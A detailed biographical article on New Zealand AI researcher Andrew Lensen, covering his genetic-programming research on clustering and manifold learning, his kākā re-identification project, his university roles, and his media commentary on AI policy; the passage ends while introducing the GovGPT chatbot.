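# Andrew Lensen: AI researcher, lecturer and public commentator in New Zealand

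## Student years and doctoral research, 2012 to 2019

Andrew Lensen is a computer scientist in New Zealand who works on explainable artificial intelligence, methods that let people see why a model gives a particular output. He is a senior lecturer and directs the artificial intelligence programme at Te Herenga Waka—Victoria University of Wellington, and he often comments in the national media on how the country should govern AI. Universities New Zealand (2026) named him one of two winners of that year's Critic and Conscience of Society Award, given annually to academics who act as public critics.

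Lensen earned all three of his degrees in computer science at Victoria University of Wellington. His staff profile there, *Andrew Lensen*, dates the bachelor's degree to 2012–2014, a first-class honours year to 2015 and the doctorate to 2016–2019. The short biography on the same page gives 2015, 2016 and 2019 instead, as does the one at The Conversation, a news site that academics write for. Those appear to be the years the university awarded the degrees.

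### The Wellington group and the first papers

Lensen did his doctoral work in the university's Evolutionary Computation Research Group. Evolutionary computation methods solve a problem by keeping many candidate solutions, selecting the better ones and varying them over many generations. Mengjie Zhang led the group, whose members applied these methods to computer vision, data mining and problems with several competing objectives.

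Zhang and Bing Xue supervised Lensen's thesis and became his regular co-authors. According to the author notes in Lensen, Xue and Zhang's *Genetic Programming for Evolving a Front of Interpretable Models for Data Visualisation* (2020), Zhang was a Fellow of both the Royal Society of New Zealand and the IEEE, the international engineering association. At the time, Xue chaired the IEEE task force on evolutionary feature selection and construction, nearly the same subject as Lensen's doctorate. By the time *Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning* (2021) appeared, Xue was a professor with more than 300 papers.

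Lensen was already publishing in his honours year. Langdon's *Genetic Programming Bibliography entries for Andrew Lensen* begins with a 2015 conference paper on detecting algae in river images, which Lensen wrote with Harith Al-Sahaf, Zhang and Brijesh Verma. He then wrote two papers on image classification with Al-Sahaf, Zhang and Xue, published in 2015 and 2016. The later one used a single evolved program to find the useful region of an image, extract and combine features from it, and classify the image. Image classification normally starts from examples that someone has labelled. For his doctorate, Lensen moved to unlabelled data but kept genetic programming as his main tool.

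### How genetic programming works

That tool was genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation in which each candidate is a small program or formula, usually drawn as a tree. The bottom of the tree holds constants and features (the measured columns of a dataset). Each branching point above applies an operation, such as adding two values or taking the larger one, and the number produced at the top is a new feature.

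An invented illustration shows the mechanics. Three river sites have three measurements each, on a scale from 0 to 1: temperature T, nitrate N and flow F. Site A has the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Site B has 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and site C has 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Suppose one tree computes

(T × N) + max(F, 0.3)

The tree turns three features into one, whose value is 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70 for site A, 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.00 for site B and 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72 for site C.

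The algorithm rates the tree with a fitness score, which in this example depends on whether each site's neighbours stay in the same order of closeness. Across all three features, site B is 0.87 from C and 1.00 from A, so C is its nearest neighbour. On the new scale, B is 0.28 from C and 0.30 from A, so C is still the nearest, though only narrowly. The order also stays the same for the other two sites, so the tree gets the maximum score.

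A run starts with a population of random trees, often about a thousand. The algorithm scores them all and then chooses parents, usually by tournament, in which it draws a handful of trees at random and takes the fittest. Crossover cuts a branch from each of two parents and swaps the branches. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen branch with a new random one. If a mutation replaces max(F, 0.3) in the tree above with N, the sites score 0.90, 0.60 and 1.02, which puts B closer to A than to C. That order is wrong, so the tree's fitness falls and it will probably have no offspring. After a hundred or a thousand generations, the algorithm returns the best surviving tree.

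Training a neural network normally requires a gradient, a calculation of how the error would change if each internal number moved slightly. This rules out scores that change in jumps, like the neighbour ordering above. Genetic programming can use them because its search needs only the score itself. The drawback is computing time, since every tree in every generation has to be scored.

### The question of the thesis

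Unsupervised learning means finding patterns in data without labels that give the right answer. This becomes much harder when a dataset has many features, because the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of features. The two standard remedies, together called "feature manipulation", are feature selection, which keeps the most useful features and drops the rest, and feature construction, which combines features into fewer, more informative ones.

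Lensen's supervisors had been working on evolutionary feature manipulation for some time. Xue and Zhang (2017), in *Evolutionary Feature Manipulation in Data Mining/Big Data*, started from the old rule of garbage in, garbage out. Binh Tran, another Wellington doctoral student, studied labelled datasets with thousands of features in *Evolutionary Computation for Feature Manipulation in Classification on High-dimensional Data* (2021). The thesis is dated 2021 because the library posted it online that year.

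Lensen received his doctorate in 2019 for his thesis, *Evolutionary Feature Manipulation in Unsupervised Learning*, which went online in 2021. He asked why almost nobody had used evolutionary feature manipulation on unlabelled data, given that unsupervised learning is more sensitive to high dimensionality than supervised learning. He then tried it on three kinds of task. Two of the thesis's four contributions concern clustering, and the other two concern manifold learning, which reduces many features to a few dimensions, and the creation of test datasets.

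### Clustering with fewer features

Clustering means sorting unlabelled instances (the rows of a dataset) into groups of similar ones. Lensen's earliest doctoral work used particle swarm optimisation for this, a relative of genetic programming in which each candidate solution is a list of numbers. The algorithm repeatedly moves each candidate towards the best position that candidate has reached so far and the best that others in the swarm have reached. A single list can encode both which features to keep and where the clusters lie, so one search can choose both.

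*Particle swarm optimisation representations for simultaneous clustering and feature selection* (2016) compared two ways to represent a cluster's location, as a centroid (the average of its members) or as a medoid (an actual member near the middle). *Using particle swarm optimisation and the silhouette metric* (Lensen, Xue and Zhang, 2017) also estimated the number of clusters, which many methods require the user to supply. The thesis developed this work into a three-stage algorithm with a new medoid-based representation. Lensen reported that the algorithm used fewer features and produced better clusters.

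He then turned to feature construction. In *New representations in genetic programming for feature construction in k-means clustering*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2017) used genetic programming to build features for k-means, a popular algorithm that divides data into k groups around k average points. *Genetic Programming for Evolving Similarity Functions for Clustering* (Lensen, Xue and Zhang, 2019) was more ambitious and replaced the measure of similarity. Ordinary distance counts every feature equally, so in the paper's example of daily weather records, the day of the week would count as much as the rainfall.

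Their method evolves trees that score how similar two instances are. It links each instance to its most similar neighbour, and every connected chain of links becomes a cluster. The fitness score is higher when instances share a cluster with their near neighbours, and when clusters are far apart and contain no isolated member. The best version used seven trees at once and added their outputs together, so that a tree could specialise in one part of the data.

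Lensen and colleagues compared this method with six others on 17 synthetic datasets. It had the best average agreement with the true clusters on six of them. MOCK, an earlier evolutionary method, and a simple rule that links every instance to its three nearest neighbours were each best on four. On the three datasets with well-formed round clusters, MOCK or another graph method, Markov clustering, beat the new method. The new method's main advantage was consistency. On the datasets with 100 or 1,000 features, its average agreement never fell below 0.77, while MOCK's ranged from 0.43 to 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

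In his thesis, Lensen also promised readable results, and here the authors examined one evolved solution for a dataset of 1,000 features and 20 clusters. Its seven trees used 15 of the features and scored 0.96, well above the method's average of 0.81 on this dataset. The three-neighbour rule scored 0.945. The authors did not test the method on real-world data because they could find only datasets with class labels, and classes need not match natural clusters.

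### Making feature selection harder

Another part of the thesis was for people who test algorithms. In *Automatically evolving difficult benchmark feature selection datasets with genetic programming*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2018) observed that inventors of feature selection methods each claim superior performance, but test on such varied data that a fair comparison is very difficult. One remedy is to add bad features to a dataset and see which methods reject them. Random noise is easy to add, but redundant features, which repeat information already in another feature, are harder to fake well because a simple copy or multiple is trivial to spot.

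In *Generating Redundant Features with Unsupervised Multi-Tree Genetic Programming*, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2018) evolved five trees for each original feature, each producing a new feature. They scored the trees using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another. The score was the lowest mutual information between the original feature and any of the five new ones, minus the highest average mutual information between any new feature and the other four. It therefore favoured trees that repeated the original feature in different ways. They also penalised the score whenever a new feature captured less than 0.7 of the original's information.

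The additions brought the Vehicle dataset from 18 features to 108. A standard feature selection algorithm's test accuracy fell from 0.710 on the original data to 0.473 on the augmented data, where it picked several redundant features and missed many of the useful ones. Three of four ordinary classifiers lost little accuracy or gained slightly when given all the features, so the added features misled selection in particular. But the 0.473 figure comes from one augmented dataset, the median of the 30 runs, and on the much easier Iris dataset, accuracy in the median run fell only from 0.967 to 0.933. The authors called the results preliminary.

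### Can genetic programming do manifold learning too?

Near the end of his doctorate, Lensen published its best-known paper, *Can Genetic Programming Do Manifold Learning Too?* In it, Lensen, Xue and Zhang (2019) proposed what they described as the first use of genetic programming for manifold learning. Langdon marks it as a best paper of EuroGP 2019, the European genetic programming conference, held in Leipzig.

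Manifold learning reduces data with many measured features to a few dimensions while keeping its structure. It assumes that most real datasets are redundant, so their instances lie on or near a simpler curved surface (the manifold) inside the space defined by all the features. Many then regarded t-SNE as the best method for plotting data. It places similar instances close together on a page, but it gives no formula linking their positions to the original features, and adding a new instance means running the whole process again.

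The Wellington method, GP-MaL, evolves one tree per output dimension. A two-dimensional plot needs two trees, and its axes are their formulas. The trees could use addition, multiplication, maximum, minimum, an if-then choice, a sum over five inputs and two curved functions borrowed from neural networks. The fitness score is the neighbour ordering of the river example in fuller form:

$$\text{Fitness} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{I}\ \sum_{a \in N_I} \text{Agreement}\big(|\text{Pos}(a, N_I) - \text{Pos}(a, N'_I)|\big)$$

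Here n is the number of instances. N_I is the list of instance I's neighbours in order of closeness in the original data, and N′_I is the same list after the trees have transformed the data. Pos gives a neighbour's place in a list. If the original order is 1, 2, 3 and the new order is 2, 3, 1, the neighbours have moved by two, one and one places. Agreement converts each shift into a weight using a bell curve of width 20. If that width is the standard deviation, a neighbour that doesn't move has a weight of 1, a shift of one place gives 0.96, and a shift of 20 places gives 0.32. Small shifts lower the weight only slightly, which gives evolution a smoother fitness landscape to search.

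Sorting every neighbour of every instance for every tree would have been too slow, so the method checked the ten nearest neighbours, then ten of the next 20, ten of the next 40, and so on. For a dataset of 2,000 instances, this meant checking about 77 neighbours per instance. The time saved made it practical to run 1,000 generations with a population of 1,024.

They tested GP-MaL on ten datasets, ranging from Wine, with 178 instances and 13 features, to image collections with 1,024 features. They reduced each dataset to two, three and five dimensions, and to the cube root of its original number of features. To judge how much structure the reduced data kept, they trained a random forest, a standard classifier, on it and measured the classifier's accuracy. They used the labels only at this stage, because the fitness score does not need them. They compared GP-MaL with four other methods: principal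 component analysis (PCA), which forms weighted sums of features; multidimensional scaling (MDS), which tries to preserve distances; locally linear embedding (LLE), which describes each instance through its neighbours; and t-SNE. Every method ran 40 times on each dataset.

The table gives the number of datasets, out of ten, on which GP-MaL did significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.

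| Rival | 2 dimensions | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | Cube root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 8–1–1 | 6–3–1 | 4–5–1 | 6–4–0 |
| MDS | 6–3–1 | 5–5–0 | 5–5–0 | 5–3–2 |
| LLE | 4–5–1 | 7–3–0 | 7–3–0 | 7–2–1 |
| t-SNE | 2–8–0 | 4–6–0 | 6–4–0 | 6–4–0 |

GP-MaL lost most clearly in two-dimensional plots, the most common use of manifold learning. On COIL20, a set of object images, its accuracy in two dimensions was 0.628, against 0.948 for t-SNE. On the MNIST image data, it trailed both t-SNE and LLE at every number of dimensions tested. It beat t-SNE more often than not at five dimensions and above, but t-SNE was built for two or three. With more dimensions, t-SNE's accuracy on COIL20 fell to 0.730, while GP-MaL's rose to 0.913.

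Its best results came on smaller datasets. With two dimensions it scored 0.955 on Wine, compared with 0.764 for PCA, the next-best method. Differences in data preparation may explain some of that gap. The trees used scaled features, but Lensen and colleagues do not mention scaling the data for the other methods. One column of Wine has values in the hundreds or more, while most of the others stay in single or double digits, and a column like that can dominate any method based on raw distance or variance.

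The main argument for the method was how readable its trees could be. On Madelon, an artificial dataset with 500 features, one solution used five trees and reached an accuracy of 87.8%. Four were small enough to read. One of these was a single feature. Another returned a second feature, either unchanged or transformed by a curve, depending on the value of a third, which points to an interaction that an analyst could check. The fifth tree was larger, and only its top was easy to interpret. In a solution for MFAT, another image dataset, one of the two trees added two features together, and the other contained 73. The fitness score did not favour short formulas, and the paper lists changing this as an obvious next step.

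In 2019, plotting the MFAT dataset on two axes with explicit formulas gave an accuracy of 0.639, about 30 percentage points below the 0.935 achieved with t-SNE, and one of the formulas could still be too long to follow. Lensen kept working on this trade-off between accuracy and interpretability in later manifold-learning papers, after he had joined the university's staff.

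## University posts and research since the doctorate, 2019 to 2026

Lensen has spent his whole academic career at Victoria University of Wellington. He was a postdoctoral research fellow from 2019 to 2020, then became a lecturer on 6 July 2020 and a senior lecturer on 1 January 2023. From May 2022 to September 2024 he also coordinated taught postgraduate study in the School of Engineering and Computer Science. He became programme director for artificial intelligence on 1 October 2024, and the university still lists him in that post.

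### The AI degrees and his courses

A programme director looks after the degrees in a subject, which usually means keeping the courses consistent and advising students on what to take. For example, IDP, a student recruitment company, tells applicants for Wellington's Master of Artificial Intelligence to talk to the programme director if they hope to start mid-year.

The degrees already existed when Lensen took over. The master's degree dates from 2021, when he was a new lecturer. Victoria University of Wellington's *Master of Artificial Intelligence* calls it the first of its kind in New Zealand. It takes three trimesters, with two-thirds of the credit for courses and one-third for a research essay and project. In May 2022 the university announced the country's first undergraduate major in AI, according to OpenGov Asia, a news site on technology in government. The major is part of a three-year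 Bachelor of Science and can be combined with subjects such as biology or health, according to the university's *Leading the way in Artificial Intelligence*. Students can also study AI in an honours year or a doctorate.

Lensen mainly teaches two courses, according to Victoria University of Wellington. AIML131 is the introductory course, and Lensen wrote its exam for the second trimester of 2023. AIML430, Applications and Implications of Artificial Intelligence, is the only taught course that every master's student must take. According to a description reproduced on *Master of Artificial intelligence*, a personal website, it covers the kinds of problem that AI can solve, the good and bad consequences of using it, and the ethical principles that developers should consider. Lensen's research students work on subjects including flood forecasting, hearing aids and safety tools for the algorithms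 that government agencies use.

### From manifold learning to explainable AI

Lensen now describes his main field as explainable and interdisciplinary AI, with genetic programming as one of its methods. In the public radio broadcaster RNZ's feature *Putting AI to use in Aotearoa* (2025), he explained that researchers can either use models simple enough to understand or probe complex ones for clues about how they work. Simple models may perform worse, so there is a trade-off between performance and trust. Genetic programming produces simple models, at least when its formulas stay short.

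Lensen's 2019 method for manifold learning, GP-MaL, evolved one formula for each axis of the reduced data. The user had to choose the number of axes in advance, which is hard with an unfamiliar dataset. Lensen, Zhang and Xue (2020) removed that requirement in *Multi-Objective Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning*. In their method, GP-MaL-MO, a mutation can add or remove a tree, which is the formula for one axis. The search has two goals, to keep each instance's neighbours in order and to use few trees. It returns a "front", a set of solutions in which none beats another on both goals, and the user picks from these.

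GP-MaL-MO also scores neighbour order differently. It replaces the bell curve of 2019 with Spearman's rank correlation, a standard measure of how well two rankings agree. If each of an instance's n neighbours shifts by d places, the cost is

$$\text{Cost} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A cost of 0 means the order is intact, and a cost of 1 means it has reversed. If three neighbours in the order 1, 2, 3 end up as 2, 3, 1, the squared shifts add up to 6, the correlation is −0.5 and the cost is 0.75. This version doesn't require choosing a curve width. The team later wrote in *Genetic Programming for Manifold Learning* that GP-MaL-MO had cut the number of dimensions by up to 95% without any significant loss of structure.

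In a January 2020 preprint, Lensen and colleagues introduced GP-tSNE, a method for making two-dimensional plots that trades visual quality against the complexity of the formulas. They noted that the developers of UMAP, a popular newer rival to t-SNE, themselves recommend simpler linear methods to anyone who critically needs interpretability. With GP-tSNE, Lensen and colleagues tried to avoid forcing users to choose between those simpler methods and less interpretable ones. It borrows its measure of visual quality from t-SNE and produces a range of plots in a single run, from rough ones with short formulas to sharper ones with long formulas. The user can start with a simple plot and see what each extra piece of formula adds.

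The team returned to accuracy in an August 2021 preprint. They had concluded that their earlier fitness scores favoured the overall shape of the data at the expense of each instance's immediate neighbourhood. A classifier depends on that neighbourhood, because instances placed among the wrong neighbours end up in the wrong class. GP-MaL-LT therefore uses only the K nearest neighbours and penalises the loss of any of them, with a heavier penalty for closer ones. With K set to 10, losing the second-nearest neighbour adds a penalty of 0.8 and losing the ninth adds 0.1. Neighbours that stay but change order add a smaller penalty. In tests on 12 datasets against five other methods, it often performed better than the others and clearly improved on GP-MaL.

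### Penalising complexity

By 2023, the Wellington group was treating explainability as a subject in its own right, and that year Lensen and four co-authors published a survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence by genetic programming*. *Genetic Programming for Explainable Manifold Learning* (Cravens, Lensen and colleagues, 2024) then made simplicity a goal of manifold learning with any number of axes. Its method, GP-EMaL, kept the neighbour-order cost function of GP-MaL-MO but replaced the second goal, the number of trees, with a detailed measure of complexity.

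Under this measure, each operation in a tree adds an amount of complexity that depends on L and R, the complexities of the two branches below it. Addition and subtraction add L + R. Multiplication and division add L × R, or the larger of L and R if that is greater. All other functions, such as taking a maximum or applying a curve, add 2 to the power of L + R. If L = 3 and R = 2, these amounts are 5, 6 and 32. The last kind of function is therefore practical only near the bottom of a tree, where the branches are small and a reader can see what goes into it.

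Lopsided trees are also penalised. If the branches on either side of an operation differ in size by Δ nodes, the penalty is 2^Δ − 1, so a five-node branch opposite a two-node branch adds 7. Trees that exceed three-quarters of the maximum size receive a further penalty. Users can change the penalty for each operation, since a physicist may find a sine wave easier to read than an accountant would.

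Cravens and colleagues tested GP-EMaL against its predecessor, GP-MaL-MO, on seven datasets with between 13 and 1,024 features, running it 30 times on each. They trained classifiers on the reduced data and compared the classifiers' accuracy with the size of the trees. On the three datasets with the fewest features, GP-EMaL matched the accuracy of a classifier that used every original feature, with much simpler trees than GP-MaL-MO's. On MFEAT, a set of handwritten digits, it reached about 97% accuracy with as few as 40 nodes, whereas GP-MaL-MO reached about 93% with 100.

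On harder data, GP-EMaL's simpler trees scored lower than GP-MaL-MO's. In a comparison of typical solutions for COIL20, a set of object images, GP-EMaL scored 94.2% and its largest tree had seven nodes, while GP-MaL-MO scored 99.1% with a largest tree of 31 nodes. On Isolet, a set of spoken letters, GP-EMaL stayed about ten percentage points below the classifier that used all the features, however complex its trees became. GP-MaL-MO closed the gap, but needed about 1,000 nodes and 300 features.

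The trees are simpler, but they may not help people understand the data better. The COIL20 solution has 20 short trees, so a reader has to make sense of 20 axes and can't plot them all together. The inputs are also single pixels, which mean little on their own. Cravens and colleagues used simplicity as a stand-in for interpretability and left tests with users to future work.

### A chatbot to explain the formulas

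Even a short formula can confuse someone who doesn't know the method. In *Explaining Genetic Programming Trees using Large Language Models*, Maddigan, Lensen and Xue (2024) tried using a chatbot to explain the trees. Their web dashboard, GP4NLDR, runs the evolutionary search on a dataset, displays the trees and lets the user ask questions about them. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind early versions of ChatGPT.

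The dashboard sends the model a long instruction containing the formulas, the names of the features, the meaning of each operator and the classification accuracy before and after the reduction. It sends none of the raw data. If a question contains a specialist term such as "gpmal", the system also searches the group's own papers and adds relevant passages. The researchers added this step because ChatGPT can invent meanings for such terms. When they asked the ordinary ChatGPT website what GP-MaL was, it replied that the name stood for "Generative Pretrained Transformer for Malicious Software" and gave a convincing explanation of this false meaning.

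They tried the dashboard on three datasets. On a medical dataset about skin disease, they asked, "What if I am really old and itchy?" The chatbot connected the question to the features for age and itching, and correctly answered that neither appeared in the formulas. On the COIL20 dataset, they asked in French whether the reduction was good. The chatbot replied in French that it was not very good, because accuracy had fallen from 0.987 to 0.638.

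The Wine example is a harder test of explanation. The search reduced 13 chemical measurements to two axes. One was simply the level of flavanoids. The other was a formula with two constants and several nested functions. Because the system scales every feature to between 0 and 1, parts of that formula do nothing, and a little algebra shortens it to

sigmoid(max(0, proline − colour)) × (colour + alcohol + 0.5951)

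The sigmoid part varies only between 0.50 and 0.73, so the axis mostly measures colour intensity plus alcohol, with a boost for wines in which proline, an amino acid, exceeds colour on the scaled measurements. When the researchers asked the chatbot to explain this axis, it named the three features and described why each matters in wine. It did not mention how the formula combines them, which is the main advantage of a formula over a list of important features.

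Maddigan and colleagues judged the answers themselves by checking them against the trees, and planned a later user study. When the paper appeared in March 2024, other researchers were already using language models within the search to write and revise candidate programs, and more such methods followed later that year. *EvoSpeak* (2025) combines the two interests by applying language models to interpretable heuristics (rules of thumb for making decisions) evolved by genetic programming.

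### Recognising individual kākā

Lensen's best-documented applied project is on identifying individual kākā, a threatened forest parrot. Conservationists brought a small captive-bred population to Zealandia, a fenced sanctuary in Wellington, more than 20 years ago. The birds have since spread across the city, where they nest in attics, pull gutters apart and sometimes die of lead or bait poisoning. Ecologists have traditionally tracked them with coloured leg bands, but there are now too many birds to band.

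Lensen works on identifying individual kākā with Rachael Shaw, a behavioural ecologist at the same university. They put a motion-triggered camera inside a feeder at Zealandia to film each bird's head in profile as it eats. In the project's first paper, *Feature-based Image Matching for Identifying Individual Kākā*, O'Sullivan, Escott and colleagues (2023) looked for distinctive points in each image and matched them between images. They chose this approach because it needs no training on labelled birds. Classifiers that need such training struggle when a new bird joins the population.

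In a 2024 conference paper, *Re-identification of individual kākā: An explainable DINO-based model*, Maddigan, Ehrhardt, Lensen and Shaw switched to DINOv2, an image model that Meta trained on unlabelled pictures. For this paper, it turned each picture into a list of 384 numbers, with similar pictures getting similar lists. The team still had to choose the video frames themselves, taking every tenth frame and throwing out those that were blurry or didn't show the whole head and beak.

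Maddigan, Lensen and Shaw (2025), in *Re-Identifying Kākā with AI-Automated Video Key Frame Extraction*, automated that choice. They had three sets of videos, from November 2021, from November 2022 to early January 2023, and from 11 days in January 2023. Their method works in four steps:

1. A detection model finds the bird in each frame and crops the picture around it. The team adapted this model to kākā with 361 training images.
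2. The system discards the fifth of the frames with the most movement, which are likely to be blurred.
3. DINOv2 converts the remaining pictures to numbers. A clustering algorithm sorts them into between 5 and 20 groups and keeps one picture from each, so that the selection covers different poses.
4. The system compares each chosen picture with those from all the other videos in the set and finds the closest match. Each match counts as a vote for a bird, and the bird with the most votes wins.

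The team used leg bands to check the system's answers. The table shows the percentage of videos in which the system identified the bird correctly with each of three ways of choosing frames. The clustering column gives the results for a medoid-based algorithm.

| Videos from | Birds | Videos | Chosen by hand | Five at random | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 7 | 128 | 95.3 | 98.4 | 96.1 |
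| November 2022 to January 2023 | 15 | 1,821 | 97.9 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| January 2023 | 14 | 517 | 98.3 | 98.6 | 98.8 |

Clustering did no better than picking five sharp frames at random, and the team found no statistically significant difference between any of its automated methods. Those methods significantly beat the hand-chosen frames only on the middle set, where the team had previously kept just one or two frames per video. The improvement there probably came from voting over more frames. Automation still saves the labour of choosing frames by hand.

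The high accuracy also depends on an easy setting. Every bird in the main test was already in the database, and the system compared each video only with others from the same period, so the results don't show whether it would recognise a bird a year later. In a harder test, the team matched 795 hand-chosen pictures from 2021 against a pool of 5,977 that included unbanded birds. DINOv2's accuracy on those pictures fell from 93.8% in the main test to 69.9%. The older point-matching method did better, at 78.8%, but only with specially designed masks to hide the background and the feeding nozzle.

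Forest footage will be even harder. As a rough guide, the DINOv2 models in *Self-supervised Learning on Camera Trap Footage Yields a Strong Universal Face Embedder* (2025), which were trained on wild footage, identified individual chimpanzees with 78% to 82% accuracy. Maddigan and colleagues also expect lower accuracy once they add recordings from forest trails.

The project's explainability work has already shown that the AI was using posture to tell birds apart, Lensen said in RNZ's *How artificial intelligence may help NZ birds* (2024). The researchers had expected beaks to be the easiest way. Relying on posture could become a problem away from the feeder, since a bird that always leans the same way to reach a nozzle may stand quite differently on a branch.

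The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment awarded the project $1 million in 2024 from its Smart Ideas fund, which approved 53 of 351 applications that year. The grant runs until March 2028 and pays for more cameras and tests against natural backgrounds. It also supports research that draws on mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge) and aims to reconnect Māori with a bird that Lensen said they saw as a god before colonisation.

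### Other funded projects

Victoria University of Wellington lists a dozen grants and awards on Lensen's profile, with funders and dates but not his role in each project. Apart from kākā research and personal awards, they are:

| Subject | Funder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting irrigated land | Callaghan Innovation, a government agency | March 2021 to September 2022 |
| Estimating the length of tarakihi, a food fish, to reduce bycatch | Callaghan Innovation | September 2021 to September 2022 |
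| Explainable nonlinear dimensionality reduction | Victoria University of Wellington | February 2022 to February 2024 |
| Ordinal patterns in time series | Victoria University of Wellington | February 2023 to January 2025 |
| Survey and report for the AI Forum, an industry body | NZTech, the technology industry association | April 2024 to March 2025 |
| Explainable AI for health equity, starting with cancer care | Royal Society of New Zealand | April 2025 to March 2028 |
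| Vulnerabilities in software supply chains | Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment | October 2025 to September 2029 |
| Stress, political polarisation and the use of language models | Victoria University of Wellington | February 2026 to January 2028 |

### The consultancy and the Responsible AI platform

Since 16 January 2025, Lensen has also been a director of LensenMcGavin AI, a Wellington consultancy he launched with a partner. He describes it as specialising in responsible AI in New Zealand.

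Chris McGavin of the same firm is an industry partner in a larger venture, the Responsible AI platform, or RAISE. Its founding team comes from the universities of Auckland, Canterbury, Massey, Otago, Waikato and Victoria. *Our Team*, on the platform's website, divides the members into four groups: technology; legal and ethical frameworks; systems and industry; and Māori knowledge and innovation. It lists Lensen in the technology group, as the only member with the title "Initiative Lead". The founders propose three boards, one each for governance, research direction and community advice.

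## First years as a media commentator, 2023 to August 2025

Lensen began appearing regularly in the New Zealand media in late 2023, the year he was promoted to senior lecturer. His earliest appearances with a known or likely date were a podcast, an article on the general election and a comment on an AI safety summit in Britain, all between about September and early November. By June 2026, Victoria University of Wellington listed 91 items under "engagement" on his profile, though some may not be media appearances.

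### How academics reach the media

Many New Zealand journalists find experts through the Science Media Centre, which opened in 2008. The Royal Society Te Apārangi hosts it and the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment funds it, according to SMC Global's *New Zealand Science Media Centre*. When a science story breaks, its staff collect written comments from several researchers and publish them together for reporters to use. It also suggests experts and offers training for scientists (Science Media Centre, 2017). The centre was still quoting Lensen in September 2026, in Tribe's *Should we put the brakes on AI?* (2026).

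Other outlets reprint the articles that academics write for The Conversation. Victoria University of Wellington republished Lensen's articles on the 2023 election and the 2025 AI strategy. In March 2026, the television news site 1News reprinted *AI is already creeping into election campaigns* by Lensen and Geddis (2026).

Lensen spoke to RNZ's Midday Report in July 2025. Eight weeks later, he went on Morning Report to discuss an open letter about AI regulation (RNZ, *Experts send open letter to govt calling for better AI regulation*, 2025).

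### An early podcast

Lensen recorded the podcast, Smooth Brain Society's *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, with a master's student, Amer Hussain. The episode page has no date. Lensen said in the episode that ChatGPT had come out almost a year earlier and that he hoped for an AI strategy after the election, so they probably recorded it in the weeks before the vote on 14 October 2023.

He spent part of the hour discussing how the state uses personal data. The Accident Compensation Corporation, the public accident insurer, uses a predictive model to approve routine claims, sometimes before the patient has left the doctor's office. Staff review the rest. Lensen called that review a safeguard, but suspected that claims sent to staff might be less likely to succeed.

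Lensen proposed a general law requiring that people be given an explanation of how any algorithm that uses their personal data used it and reached its result. He argued that such a law would also cover older statistical models and would last longer than one written about ChatGPT. It would require the kind of explanation studied in his own research field, explainable AI.

When asked whether AI might become sentient, Lensen said he preferred to concentrate on more immediate threats, such as lost jobs and worsening inequality. He was surprised and glad that AI had not disrupted work faster, but he still expected marketing and similar jobs to change greatly within a few years. He thought this uncertainty was a reason to consider a universal basic income.

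### The 2023 election article

In the last days of the 2023 election campaign, Lensen accused politicians of ignoring AI, in an article that Victoria University of Wellington (2023) republished from The Conversation. The leaders of the two main parties had been asked about AI in a debate. Labour's Chris Hipkins was "not sure how to do that" when it came to a possible tax on AI to support workers who lose their jobs. National's Christopher Luxon thought the country was a long way from needing such a tax, but Lensen disagreed.

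The first harm Lensen named was to jobs. He also expected more human-like bots to worsen misinformation and political polarisation, and warned that AI in health, government and employment could reinforce existing prejudice. He wrote that models trained on Western data do not account for tikanga (Māori customs) or Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should control data about themselves, and that they put minority languages at risk by defaulting to English.

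He found little in the parties' policies to address any of this:

- Labour mentioned AI twice in a 74-page manifesto. It promised affected workers a "just transition" but did not describe one.
- National promised a minister of technology who would ensure "safe and ethical" use, without explaining what that meant or how the minister would enforce it.
- The Greens had principles for digital technology in general, but nothing specific to AI.
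- The other parties did not seem to have technology policies on their websites.

The Spinoff, a news and culture site, also found AI conspicuously absent from the major parties' platforms that month.

Lensen asked for stronger privacy laws that would treat data as a taonga (treasure) and require informed consent before anyone used it to train AI. He wanted specialist police to investigate the criminal use of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) for identity theft or revenge porn. He also wanted rules on what the state may automate, and gave decisions on benefits and low-level sentencing as examples. He asked for investment in the workforce and in Māori-led AI research, and for a way to keep profits from local data in the country. The article gives little detail on how any of this would work or what it would cost.

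Two of its claims need qualifying. Lensen wrote that the United States had lost 4,000 jobs to AI in May 2023 alone. The figure appears to come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that counts announced layoffs. It attributed about 3,900 of that month's roughly 80,000 announced cuts to AI. The firm's count relies on the reasons employers give, so it does not measure how many people actually lost their jobs because of AI. Lensen also wrote that the European Union expected to pass its AI Act by the end of 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, but the Act became law only in 2024.

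### The AI safety summit

A few weeks after the election, Britain hosted a summit on the risks of the most advanced AI systems. New Zealand did not sign its declaration. In the Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), Lensen welcomed the summit but accused many technology executives of scaremongering about AI taking over the world. He was much more worried about the next five years, citing bias, discrimination and misalignment (AI behaviour that conflicts with society's views). He hoped the summit would produce international standards for New Zealand to use in its own rules, because the country was "floundering" on regulation.

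Albert Bifet, who directed the University of Waikato's AI institute, was more worried about excessive rules. He thought Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a good point in opposing them. Bifet argued that the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, by warning of AI's dangers, might inadvertently help companies that wanted open research and open-source code banned to protect their business. Lensen's proposals in 2023 mostly concerned how organisations use AI and personal data, so Bifet's objection only partly applies to them.

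### GovGPT and Project Vend

GovGPT was a government chatbot that answered businesses' questions about public services and support. Technology minister Judith Collins announced the pilot on 11 September 2024, according to RNZ's *Government to launch AI chatbot called Gov-GPT* (2024). Callaghan Innovation had built it in less than two months with Microsoft and a Māori business network, Interest.co.nz reported in *Callaghan Innovation and Whāriki Māori Business Network develop GovGPT AI chatbot*. The chatbot used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant passages and a language model writes an answer from them.

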